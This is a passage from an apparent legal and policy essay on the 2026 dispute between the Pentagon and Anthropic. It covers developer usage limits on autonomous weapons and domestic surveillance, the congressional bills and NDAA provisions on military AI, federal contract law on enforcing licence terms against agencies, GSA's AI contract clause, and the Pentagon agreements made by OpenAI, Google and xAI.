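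The founders cannot argue that the model is too unreliable, since it already does this work well. They also cannot argue that AI has changed disaster relief in ways Congress did not foresee, because Congress has paid for trucks of water for decades. But the argument from conscience applies to them as much as to Amodei if they are sincere, and the argument from freedom to choose one's terms applies even if they are not. Anyone who defends Anthropic only on those two grounds must also defend this company.

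How much harm it does to protect a company that refuses for a bad cause depends on what the right includes. If the right only protects the company from punishment, the agency can still end the contract, buy from a rival and keep the company out of all disaster work, because the company's restriction bears directly on that work. But the agency can't tell the tax authority to drop the company's accounting software, or forbid its trucking contractors to do business with the founders. This seems tolerable even when the cause is bad, because the alternative is to let officials decide which refusals deserve punishment, and one will sometimes distrust those officials.

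A right never to be *ordered* to supply a model would be much harder to accept. On the night of the flood, with no other model set up, people might go without water because of the founders' opinions about welfare. A defender of this stronger right could make an exception for emergencies, but would then have to explain why war doesn't count as an emergency.

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic with a question of this kind. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical attack in which Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that the answer outraged Michael. The Philadelphia Inquirer’s *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave starkly different accounts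 of the discussion.

Missile defence is a hard case for Amodei's limit. His public definition of a fully autonomous weapon would cover a system that shoots down missiles by itself. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", might not cover it, because the target is a missile, not a person. The reliability argument is also less clear-cut here. Such a system could hit an airliner by mistake, but waiting for a human decision could let a missile destroy a city. A developer that cares mainly about errors should therefore weigh the likely harm from acting against the likely harm from not acting when it sets its limit, and not consider autonomy alone. Michael did not want such a limit, and wrote to Amodei that the Pentagon's world has no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

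### Limits that the developer can change

A developer can also rewrite its policy. It might add restrictions after a government customer has signed a contract, but the parties can avoid much of that risk by fixing the terms for the length of the contract. Some changes are desirable, because a developer should remove a limit that exists only because a model is unreliable when the model improves.

For the public, the danger is that a company can drop a limit as freely as it adopted it. No citizen had standing to object when Anthropic gave up its other restrictions on Pentagon use, and it kept the last two because its leaders chose to. Future leaders might drop those too, and other suppliers don't have to adopt them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater".

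So mass surveillance could happen even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of it. Privacy campaigners who share its concern have asked for more durable protection through legislation. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) described how agencies obtain Americans' information without a warrant, by buying it from data brokers or collecting it incidentally during foreign intelligence work. Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted Congress to close both routes.

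## The case for limits set by legislation, in war and in policing

Closing those routes by statute would take the decision away from both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Some people in the dispute want Congress to do the same for weapons. They think neither should decide, because a defence secretary can withdraw a promise as quickly as a company can rewrite its usage policy.

A week before the talks collapsed, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Anthropic may sell on the terms it likes, but wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then pick its missions. He objected to making the rules through "bilateral haggling" between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive, and doubted that it would work, since a government that Anthropic turns down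 can buy unrestricted AI from someone else. He asked readers inclined to side with Anthropic because they distrust the Trump administration to imagine a president in 2029 who wants to drop Elon Musk's xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

Advocacy groups also told the leaders of the congressional committees on defence, intelligence and oversight in a letter that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the "last line of defense for their constitutional rights", according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argued that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle the matter. The Republican senator Thom Tillis said that "Congress needs to weigh in" on a tool that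 could produce mass surveillance, as Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported. Another critic of the Pentagon in Congress, the Massachusetts Democrat Senator Markey, wanted to start with negotiation rather than a statute. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey urged the department to negotiate "enforceable safeguards" with all its AI contractors.

Legislation could also give rights to people who have none under the contract. A usage restriction that the Pentagon accepts gives Anthropic a claim in Hohfeld's sense, meaning that the Pentagon owes Anthropic a duty to comply. A woman whose phone records the Pentagon analyses is not a party to the contract, and Anthropic can waive the restriction without asking her. A statute can give her a claim of her own. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for example, lets people sue for damages if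 the government unlawfully wiretaps them. But many laws on the armed forces only impose duties on officials and leave Congress to check that they comply, so whether a new law would create such a right depends on how Congress writes it.

### What the law allows in a weapon

The international law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm. It does not explicitly require a human to choose each target. Rozenshtein noted in February that Congress had imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are allowed.

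The main American rule is therefore the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

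Much depends on the word "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observed that it has lacked a clear definition. A commander might send a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for six hours and attack any vehicle that matches the profile of a missile launcher. She has chosen the area, the hours and the type of target, but nobody approves the strike itself. The United States told a UN meeting in 2018 that human judgment does not require manual control of a weapon and can be exercised in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On that reading, the drone could well pass the Pentagon's review, although Anthropic's term would probably have barred the use of Claude in it.

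The directive is also only policy, signed by a deputy secretary, and a successor can replace it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The order gave the department 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A supplier that accepted an "any lawful use" clause because the directive seemed strict enough would have relied on a document its customer could rewrite.

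### What the law allows with bought data

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant from a judge before a search. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception for phone location records. Police now need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past movements from a phone company.

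But *Carpenter* concerned records the government had forced a company to hand over, and some agencies concluded that it does not cover purchases. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy commercial data. It had let analysts search purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Statute law leaves the same gap. A 1986 act forbids phone companies and email providers to give the government customer records without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers that buy records from phone apps and resell them.

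Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants to know where a nurse in Ohio went last month. To get this from her phone company, he needs a warrant, which requires evidence that a judge will accept. He could instead buy a file from a broker that collects locations from a weather app. The file lists times and places for each phone under an identifying number, without names. One phone is at the nurse's address at night and at her hospital during working hours, and county property records confirm who owns the house. Without a judge reviewing his reasons, he can now see that she visited a psychiatrist twice and went to a demonstration.

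The Pentagon's rules for its intelligence agencies impose some limits, such as requiring the analyst to have an authorised intelligence purpose. But a 2016 manual counts information that the public can buy as "publicly available", a category that those agencies may collect about Americans. The analyst could use a capable model to repeat the exercise for every phone at the demonstration and ask it for a list of names, employers and places of worship. Anthropic's second limit was aimed at this kind of work, and a clause allowing all lawful uses would not stop it if the agencies have read *Carpenter* correctly.

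A court might decide that they have not. Congress could also settle the matter. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 to make agencies get a warrant for this kind of data, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

### What Congress drafted in 2026

Senators introduced several bills on military AI between March and June. The Office of Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* linked one of them to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compared the proposals and found broad agreement on three prohibitions, covering nuclear launch decisions, the monitoring or profiling of people in the United States, and lethal force without meaningful human judgment. The bills differ more in their exceptions and methods.

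| Bill and sponsor | Main approach | Exception or notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, 17 March) | Relies almost entirely on the three prohibitions | The secretary may waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system errs no more often than a human |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, 2 June) | Bans AI targeting of nuclear weapons as well as launch, and sets up wider oversight | The Pentagon may delay telling Congress about some uses |
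| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly, 4 June) | Sets design and training requirements for human control | The Pentagon must keep records of targeting decisions |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff, 8 June) | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Tests must include a realistic civilian presence |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (Coons and Reed, 8 June) | Requires testing, certification and review | Exempts supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", unless Congress objects |

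Most of these ideas had a chance of becoming law only through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to go into the NDAA's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a version of the NDAA whose AI provisions drew mainly on the Coons–Reed bill. Kelly voted against it over other matters, even though it included his AI amendment.

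Under Section 1647 of the committee's version, the Pentagon would have to design and use autonomous weapons and targeting AI in ways that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The drone in the example would have trouble meeting these conditions when out of radio contact. The committee also adopted the three prohibitions without Slotkin's waiver. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep a human chain of command answerable for every use of force.

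The surveillance provision is weaker than the one on weapons. The Arms Control Association judged it less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills, and even those are open to argument. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, described Slotkin's ban as covering spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason. If a lawful purchase counts as a legal reason, the analyst with the weather app data could carry on. A rule requiring a reason specific to the nurse would stop him.

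The House version does less to restrain the Pentagon. Its Section 1524 requires the department to update Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects the update must cover, including human responsibility, testing and intervention, but leaves the department to write the rules. The House version is broader in one respect, because the update must also cover systems that "materially influence" decisions about force without firing anything themselves. Much military AI now works this way. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration in June that xAI's Grok had contributed to work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. If a person approves each strike, neither Anthropic's limit nor the Senate's prohibition clearly applies, even if that person had no time to check the model's advice.

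None of these provisions was law by 8 December. The House passed its version on 22 July. The next day the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Negotiators then combined the House's version with the Senate committee's, and were free to keep, rewrite or drop provisions from either. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Both chambers must still pass the compromise and the president must sign it.

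If Congress enacted the Senate committee's prohibitions, the forbidden uses would no longer be lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would not permit them. The prohibitions would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, Grok or a model of its own. But the five kinds of safeguard that Just Security identified in the bills concern how the military controls, tests and uses AI. None limits the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier. A developer that refused a use the new law still allowed could therefore face exclusion, as Anthropic did in February.

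### Police and other civilian agencies

Developers began refusing police work years before the Pentagon dispute. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until Congress regulated the technology, and in 2024 it wrote a similar ban into the terms for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. The news site Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement, and that its ban on domestic surveillance limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude.

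These refusals had the weaknesses that Rozenshtein described. Police who could not use Amazon's or Microsoft's system could buy searches from Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet. Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to put face recognition in them, but in December 2025 it began testing body cameras that have it with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

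Some cities and states have set limits by law. San Francisco banned face recognition by its own departments in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Maine's 2021 law forbids most government use but lets police request a search when they have probable cause in a serious crime. In 2025, Montana became the first state to stop police from buying certain electronic records that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. These laws apply whichever company makes the software, but they do not bind federal agencies, so the FBI can use face recognition in San Francisco even though the city's police cannot.

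Police have a weaker claim to judicial deference than the armed forces. A police chief does not act under the commander-in-chief, and can seldom point to secret intelligence about foreign threats or to an active war, which influenced the D.C. Circuit in April. Even the president lost when he tried to use such arguments in domestic policing. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Nixon administration's claim that national security allowed it to wiretap domestic groups without a warrant.

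Two qualifications apply. Courts make allowances for officers who must decide in seconds whether to use force, and they excuse the lack of a warrant in real emergencies. The 1972 decision also left open what the government may do about foreign powers and their agents. Federal agencies that work on terrorism or border security will therefore sometimes have a better claim than a city police department, but that claim depends on the particular operation and does not cover everything those agencies buy.

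### Slow laws and permissive laws

Legislatures are slow. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's contracting policy with one memorandum in January, while Slotkin's prohibitions, introduced in March, were still not law nine months later. In the meantime, the department signed up other suppliers. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI said they had the same two red lines as Anthropic, though critics said their commitments relied on contract language that was not legally binding. A developer's limits can apply until Congress acts, and Rozenshtein's argument does not require developers to drop them while it deliberates.

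A more serious difficulty is that Congress may permit what a developer would refuse. The Senate committee that wanted human responsibility for the use of force also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned ships. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. Legislatures can also loosen a ban soon after passing it. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, and a year later the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes.

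Such a law would weaken Anthropic's complaint that existing law is outdated, but it would not by itself oblige Anthropic to help. Permission to use autonomous weapons would give the Pentagon only a liberty in Hohfeld's sense, meaning that it could use them but no one would have a duty to supply them. Congress would have to impose that duty separately and answer to voters for it.

Statutes also need someone to enforce them. The Senate committee gave the job of checking autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. Surveillance laws are even harder to enforce because the surveillance is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls. That year Snowden revealed that the government was collecting phone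 records in bulk. It did so under a law that let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, which a secret court had interpreted to cover nearly everyone's phone records. A federal appeals court rejected that interpretation only in 2015. The phone companies had known about the orders all along and had a legal right to contest them, but the secret court noted in August 2013 that none had done so.

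## Whether a contract term can bind a government customer

A developer whose government customer breaks a usage restriction would go to court to enforce a promise, whereas those phone companies would have gone to resist a government order. In principle the developer is in a good position, because the United States lets people sue it for breach of contract and its courts mostly apply ordinary contract law. In practice, a developer that won would probably get only a small amount of money, and almost certainly could not get a judge to order the agency to stop. To win, it would first have to show that the restriction was part of a contract with the government.

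### How a restriction gets into a federal contract

The simplest way to bind a government customer is through a commercial licence. An agency buys software that a company already sells to the public, under the company's standard licence. An AI developer's usage policy is normally part of those terms.

Larger deals are usually negotiated. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a kind of agreement that Congress allows for prototypes and exempts from most procurement rules. The two sides can agree to nearly any terms, including how to settle disputes or end the agreement.

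A restriction can also reach an agency through another company, as Anthropic's did when the Pentagon used Claude Gov on partner companies' platforms. The developer then has a contract with the partner, which has its own contract with the agency. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and has a click-through agreement with the AI provider that it cannot negotiate. If that agreement forbids surveillance but the company's contract with the department does not, the department has not agreed to the ban.

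Even if the company selling to the government includes the developer's usage restrictions in its contract, the developer may be unable to enforce them, because a supplier that sells through another company generally has no contract with the government to sue on. In *Avue Technologies v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024), a federal appeals court let a software maker that had sold through a reseller take its licence claim to a contract appeals board, but did not decide whether the licence was a contract with the agency.

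The right official also has to agree. Normally only a contracting officer can commit the government, so an analyst who clicks "I agree" usually does not bind it. But the officer does not have to have read every line. In *CiyaSoft* (2018), a military contract appeals board held that the Army could be bound by the ordinary licence supplied with translation software, although its contracting officer had neither negotiated the licence nor seen it.

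### When the government may refuse commercial terms

Federal purchasing rules start from the seller's terms. *12.212 Computer software* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that most agencies follow, requires them to buy commercial software under the licences "customarily provided to the public", as long as those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement, the DFARS, has nearly the same rule in *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026). It also has a separate rule that favours commercial terms for cloud services, which matters because agencies often use a model over a network without receiving a copy.

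As TechNet and other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit, Congress has required agencies since 1994 to buy commercial technology where practicable, partly to save the time and cost of developing their own.

One of the two reasons an agency can reject a term is that it conflicts with federal law. Automatic renewal is a standard example, because it can commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. According to an official notice on govinfo, the government's publications site, terms that let a vendor end the contract when it believes the agency is in breach are also objectionable, because federal law has its own process for disputes. A usage restriction seems different from both. It costs the Treasury nothing, and no procurement law entitles an agency to use every product for every lawful purpose.

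The second reason, that the licence does not meet the government's needs, is much more useful to the Pentagon. The agency decides what it needs, with little guidance from the rules. A Federal Register (2003) notice conceded that the FAR gave contracting officers little guidance on what "would normally satisfy Government needs". Hegseth's January memorandum works as a general statement of need. If the department needs models for all lawful uses, a licence with two exceptions does not meet that need.

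But under DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, the government has "only the rights specified in the license", even if it needs more. To get more, it must negotiate, and the parties must list any extra rights in the licence or an addendum. So the Pentagon was entitled to ask Anthropic for wider terms and to buy elsewhere when it did not get them, but not to use Claude as if Anthropic had agreed.

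### Money instead of an order to stop

A private licensee that broke a contract's limit on surveillance would risk an injunction, a court order to stop. The United States faces less of that risk because sovereign immunity bars suits against it without its consent, and Congress has consented to contract suits mainly for money.

Under the Tucker Act, most contract claims against the government go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. That court can award damages, but in an ordinary contract case it cannot order an agency to keep its promise. For most procurement contracts, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 says the company must first submit its claim to the contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the government. The company can then appeal to a specialist board or sue in the same court.

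A developer usually cannot enforce a licence by suing instead in an ordinary federal trial court, under the general law that lets judges set aside unlawful agency action. Courts mostly reject such suits if they are essentially about a contract, which they decide by looking at where the right comes from and what the plaintiff wants. A suit to make an agency obey a licence fails both parts of that test, because the right comes from the licence and the plaintiff wants the agency to comply with it. Anthropic could ask the California court for orders only because its claims there rested on the Constitution and statutes, not on the Pentagon's promises.

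GSAM's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) repeats the rule in the standard terms of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes that agencies across the government use. These terms override any conflicting terms in a vendor's own licence. They allow an injunction against the government only when a statute explicitly provides for one.

GSA's terms also bar a vendor that believes an agency is in breach from suspending or revoking the licence, except as the contract allows. The vendor must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a study of how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI systems, notes that commercial contracts seldom require this. The duty is less clear outside GSA's terms. The usual federal disputes clause requires a company to keep working while a claim "arising under" the contract is pending.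 Lawyers have traditionally distinguished such claims from claims that the government breached the contract, so the duty may not apply to a breach claim. A second version of the clause, meant for work such as essential defence supplies, covers both. A developer that cut off service in the mistaken belief that it had no duty to continue could itself be in breach.

Nearly every federal procurement contract also lets the government end the deal at any time for its own *convenience*, without alleging fault. Under the standard commercial terms, it then pays for the share of the work done and for reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the profit the company expected on the rest. Courts make it pay more only if it acted in bad faith, which is very hard to prove. An agency that regrets accepting a usage restriction can therefore end the contract and buy an unrestricted model instead.

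The power to terminate has limits. Termination doesn't undo an earlier breach, and it ends the agency's right to use the model as well as its duty to follow the restriction. An agency that wants to keep using that particular model still needs the developer's agreement. The restriction therefore has some practical effect as long as the agency values the model more than the forbidden use.

### When the government changes the law

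The government can also change the rules under which it made its promise. Two old doctrines protect its freedom to do so, and the Supreme Court examined both in *United States v. Winstar* (1996).

The case came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count goodwill, an intangible asset, towards the capital the law required them to hold. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, which left banks that had relied on the promise short of the required capital. Three of them sued, and the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had to pay damages, though no opinion on the reasons won a majority.

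Under the *unmistakability doctrine*, a rule for reading contracts, courts will not find that the government has given up a sovereign power, such as the power to legislate, unless the contract says so in unmistakable terms. The leading opinion in *Winstar*, which four justices supported on most points, held that the banks did not need such terms because they were asking only to be paid for what the new law cost them, not to be exempt from it.

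The *sovereign acts doctrine* is a defence under which the government is not liable as a contractor for a breach it caused by a "public and general" act as sovereign. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from one federal agency lost money because another stopped express shipments of silk, and he recovered nothing. Under the leading opinion in *Winstar*, a law does not count as general if its main effect is to release the government from its own bargains, and even a general law excuses the government only if it made keeping the promise impossible under ordinary contract law.

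Suppose an agency has promised not to use a model for bulk surveillance. After a terrorist attack, Congress orders every agency to screen location data with all its AI tools. The agency's promise does not bind Congress, and the agency would have a good defence to a claim for damages, because the statute required it to break the promise. If Congress had only *permitted* the screening, the defence should fail, since the agency could have obeyed the law and kept its promise. The defence should also fail if a defence secretary told his staff to ignore the restrictions in existing licences, because an order about the department's own contracts is not a general act.

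So these doctrines weaken an ordinary usage restriction less than one might expect. They matter most in an emergency, when a developer might also consider its limits most important. A careful developer could specify in the contract who pays if the law changes. The winning banks persuaded the Court that their contracts had done roughly this.

### A breach, step by step

Suppose the Pentagon analyst who bought phone locations from a weather app's data broker works for an agency that has a signed licence directly with the developer, on GSA's standard terms. The agency pays $12 million a year, and its contracting officer accepted a term prohibiting the use of the model to monitor Americans in bulk. For one month, the analyst's unit gives the model the locations of everyone at a demonstration and asks for their names and employers.

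The developer would probably not find out about a violation, just as Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. GSA's standard terms preserve a vendor's right to audit its customer at the vendor's own expense, but they treat the findings as the basis for an extra charge. That suits a vendor who finds 500 people using software bought for 300, but a count of users doesn't show what they asked the model. Felder (2024), in *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses*, described detecting unlicensed use as a particular difficulty of selling to the government, even though the paper was about ordinary software on systems that were mostly not secret. The developer's best chance of learning of a violation is a leak, an inspector general's report or a journalist.

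Under the Contract Disputes Act, a developer seeking money for a breach must send the contracting officer a written claim for an exact sum and, if the claim exceeds $100,000, certify that it is made in good faith. The officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for deciding. If the officer denies the claim, the developer has 90 days to appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The Act generally does not cover "other transaction" agreements. Under one of those, the developer would follow any dispute procedure in the agreement and then probably sue in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act.

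The government might then argue that the case cannot go ahead without exposing state secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), secrecy prevented a full trial over a cancelled stealth aircraft, so the Supreme Court let each side keep what it already had and gave neither the money it wanted. A developer in that position would keep the fees it had earned but get nothing for the breach.

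The amount of damages is the weakest part of the developer's claim. Contract damages put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The agency paid every invoice, so the developer would have had the same $12 million without the breach. The developer's best argument is that the agency took a use it had not paid for. If a rival sells an unrestricted model for $15 million a year, the missing permission is worth $3 million a year, or $250,000 for the month. The government would answer that only 40 of the agency's 2,000 users were involved, which reduces the figure to $5,000. The developer may also say that it lost customers who were appalled by the news, but it would have to prove those losses, and courts are reluctant to award losses so far removed from the contract.

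The developer also can't easily deter violations by setting damages in the contract in advance. GSA's terms strike out any vendor clause that makes the government pay future penalties or damages in breach of the Anti-Deficiency Act, the law against spending money that Congress has not provided.

Copyright offers another route, even to a developer without a direct contract. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner of a copyright or patent that the government infringes can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot stop the use. The plaintiff in *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company, had sold the US Navy a little over a hundred licences for its 3D graphics software through a reseller. The Navy put the program on more than 400,000 computers. Bitmanagement asked for about $86 million, and the court awarded $154,400, based largely on how few people had used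 the program. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, upheld the award in 2025.

A developer objecting to the use of its model for surveillance would have a harder case than Bitmanagement, because the analyst made no extra copies. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), another federal appeals court held that players who used banned automation software in an online game had broken the game's terms of use but had not infringed its copyright. Using a model for a banned purpose looks similar. Courts have also not settled how far copyright protects a trained model's numerical weights.

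The developer could not stop the analyst through the Court of Federal Claims, and under GSA's terms it could not cut off the service either. It could complain to Congress or the press, if the matter is not classified, and refuse to renew the contract. Trope's account of Project Maven gives an example. Google had contracted to help the Pentagon identify objects in drone footage, and more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking it to cancel, but management declined. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and that stopping work would also have damaged the performance record that agencies consult before awarding new contracts. Google finished the work and did not seek more of it.

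### The General Services Administration's clause

On 6 March, a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA proposed a contract clause that would have removed this kind of claim. *552.239-7001 Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden the contractor's own terms, so the analyst's month of surveillance, if lawful, would not have breached the contract.

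The draft went beyond contract terms. It required that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the contractor's or the developer's discretionary policies, but said this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. These provisions are hard to reconcile, because refusals that come from training remain until someone retrains the model. GSA most likely wanted to remove the contract terms and filters and would tolerate the refusals that remained.

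The draft would also have made breaches harder to discover. It required "eyes off" handling, which let the company's staff look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. This is a sensible way to protect official secrets and citizens' records, but it would also have prevented a developer from reading prompts to check whether an agency was following the usage policy.

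Industry objected, and GSA conceded the main points. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that the second draft, of 17 June, dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals but kept limits on human access to data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described the replacement licence as limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. That protects a developer only to the extent that the scope is narrow. An agency could still write "all lawful uses" into an order, and the developer would have to accept it or decline the work.

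GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change an agency makes to its purchasing rules without first completing formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Her account of the changes since June does not mention any return of the "any lawful" licence. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) confirmed that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and that a formal rulemaking will follow.

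The final clause still leaves room for conflict. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer requests for factual information, and an agency could argue that a refusal built in by training does not meet this requirement. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. However, a contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, so GSA evidently wants some of those limits to stay in place.

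Anthropic remains a GSA supplier. A week after the clause took effect, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies would get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models, with no minimum purchase.

### What other developers agreed with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's other suppliers have handled the same two subjects differently. A term changes what the Pentagon may do only if it forbids something that the law would otherwise allow. A term that only repeats the law still gives the developer a contract claim of its own.

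OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Under its weapons term, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The term therefore requires human control only where another rule already does, a condition that Anthropic's limit did not have. The Pentagon's own directive does not always require human control.

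OpenAI replied to critics that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. If that is right, the term would hold the Pentagon to a directive that it could otherwise rewrite. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 directive by date when describing how the Pentagon must test autonomous systems, but its language on human control refers to department policy in general. The difference matters because President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June.

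The surveillance terms in OpenAI's first version also mostly restated the law. They required the Pentagon to handle private information in compliance with the Fourth Amendment and a list of intelligence laws, which it had to obey anyway. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and records the Pentagon's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The amendment adds to the law, at least as defence agencies have read it, and appears to cover the analyst and his weather-app file.

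The amendment begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could cite to argue that a lawful purchase is still allowed. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would probably not protect Americans whose records an analyst collected while pursuing a foreign target. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. This is a real additional limit, but the two parties can remove it whenever they like.

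Google's agreement for classified work allows "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported in April. It states that the system is not intended for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Read literally, that passage restricts some lawful uses. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and "appropriate", as in the directive, does not settle the hard cases. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A court could easily read the passage on surveillance and weapons as a statement of expectations. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, according to Axios, with no published exceptions.

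Only Anthropic's two terms clearly went beyond the law on both subjects, while OpenAI's amended agreement does so on surveillance. But OpenAI kept controls that Anthropic lacked. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems on them, and involve staff with security clearances. It also said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. A supplier could not simply do that under GSA's standard terms, but a negotiated agreement can allow it. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

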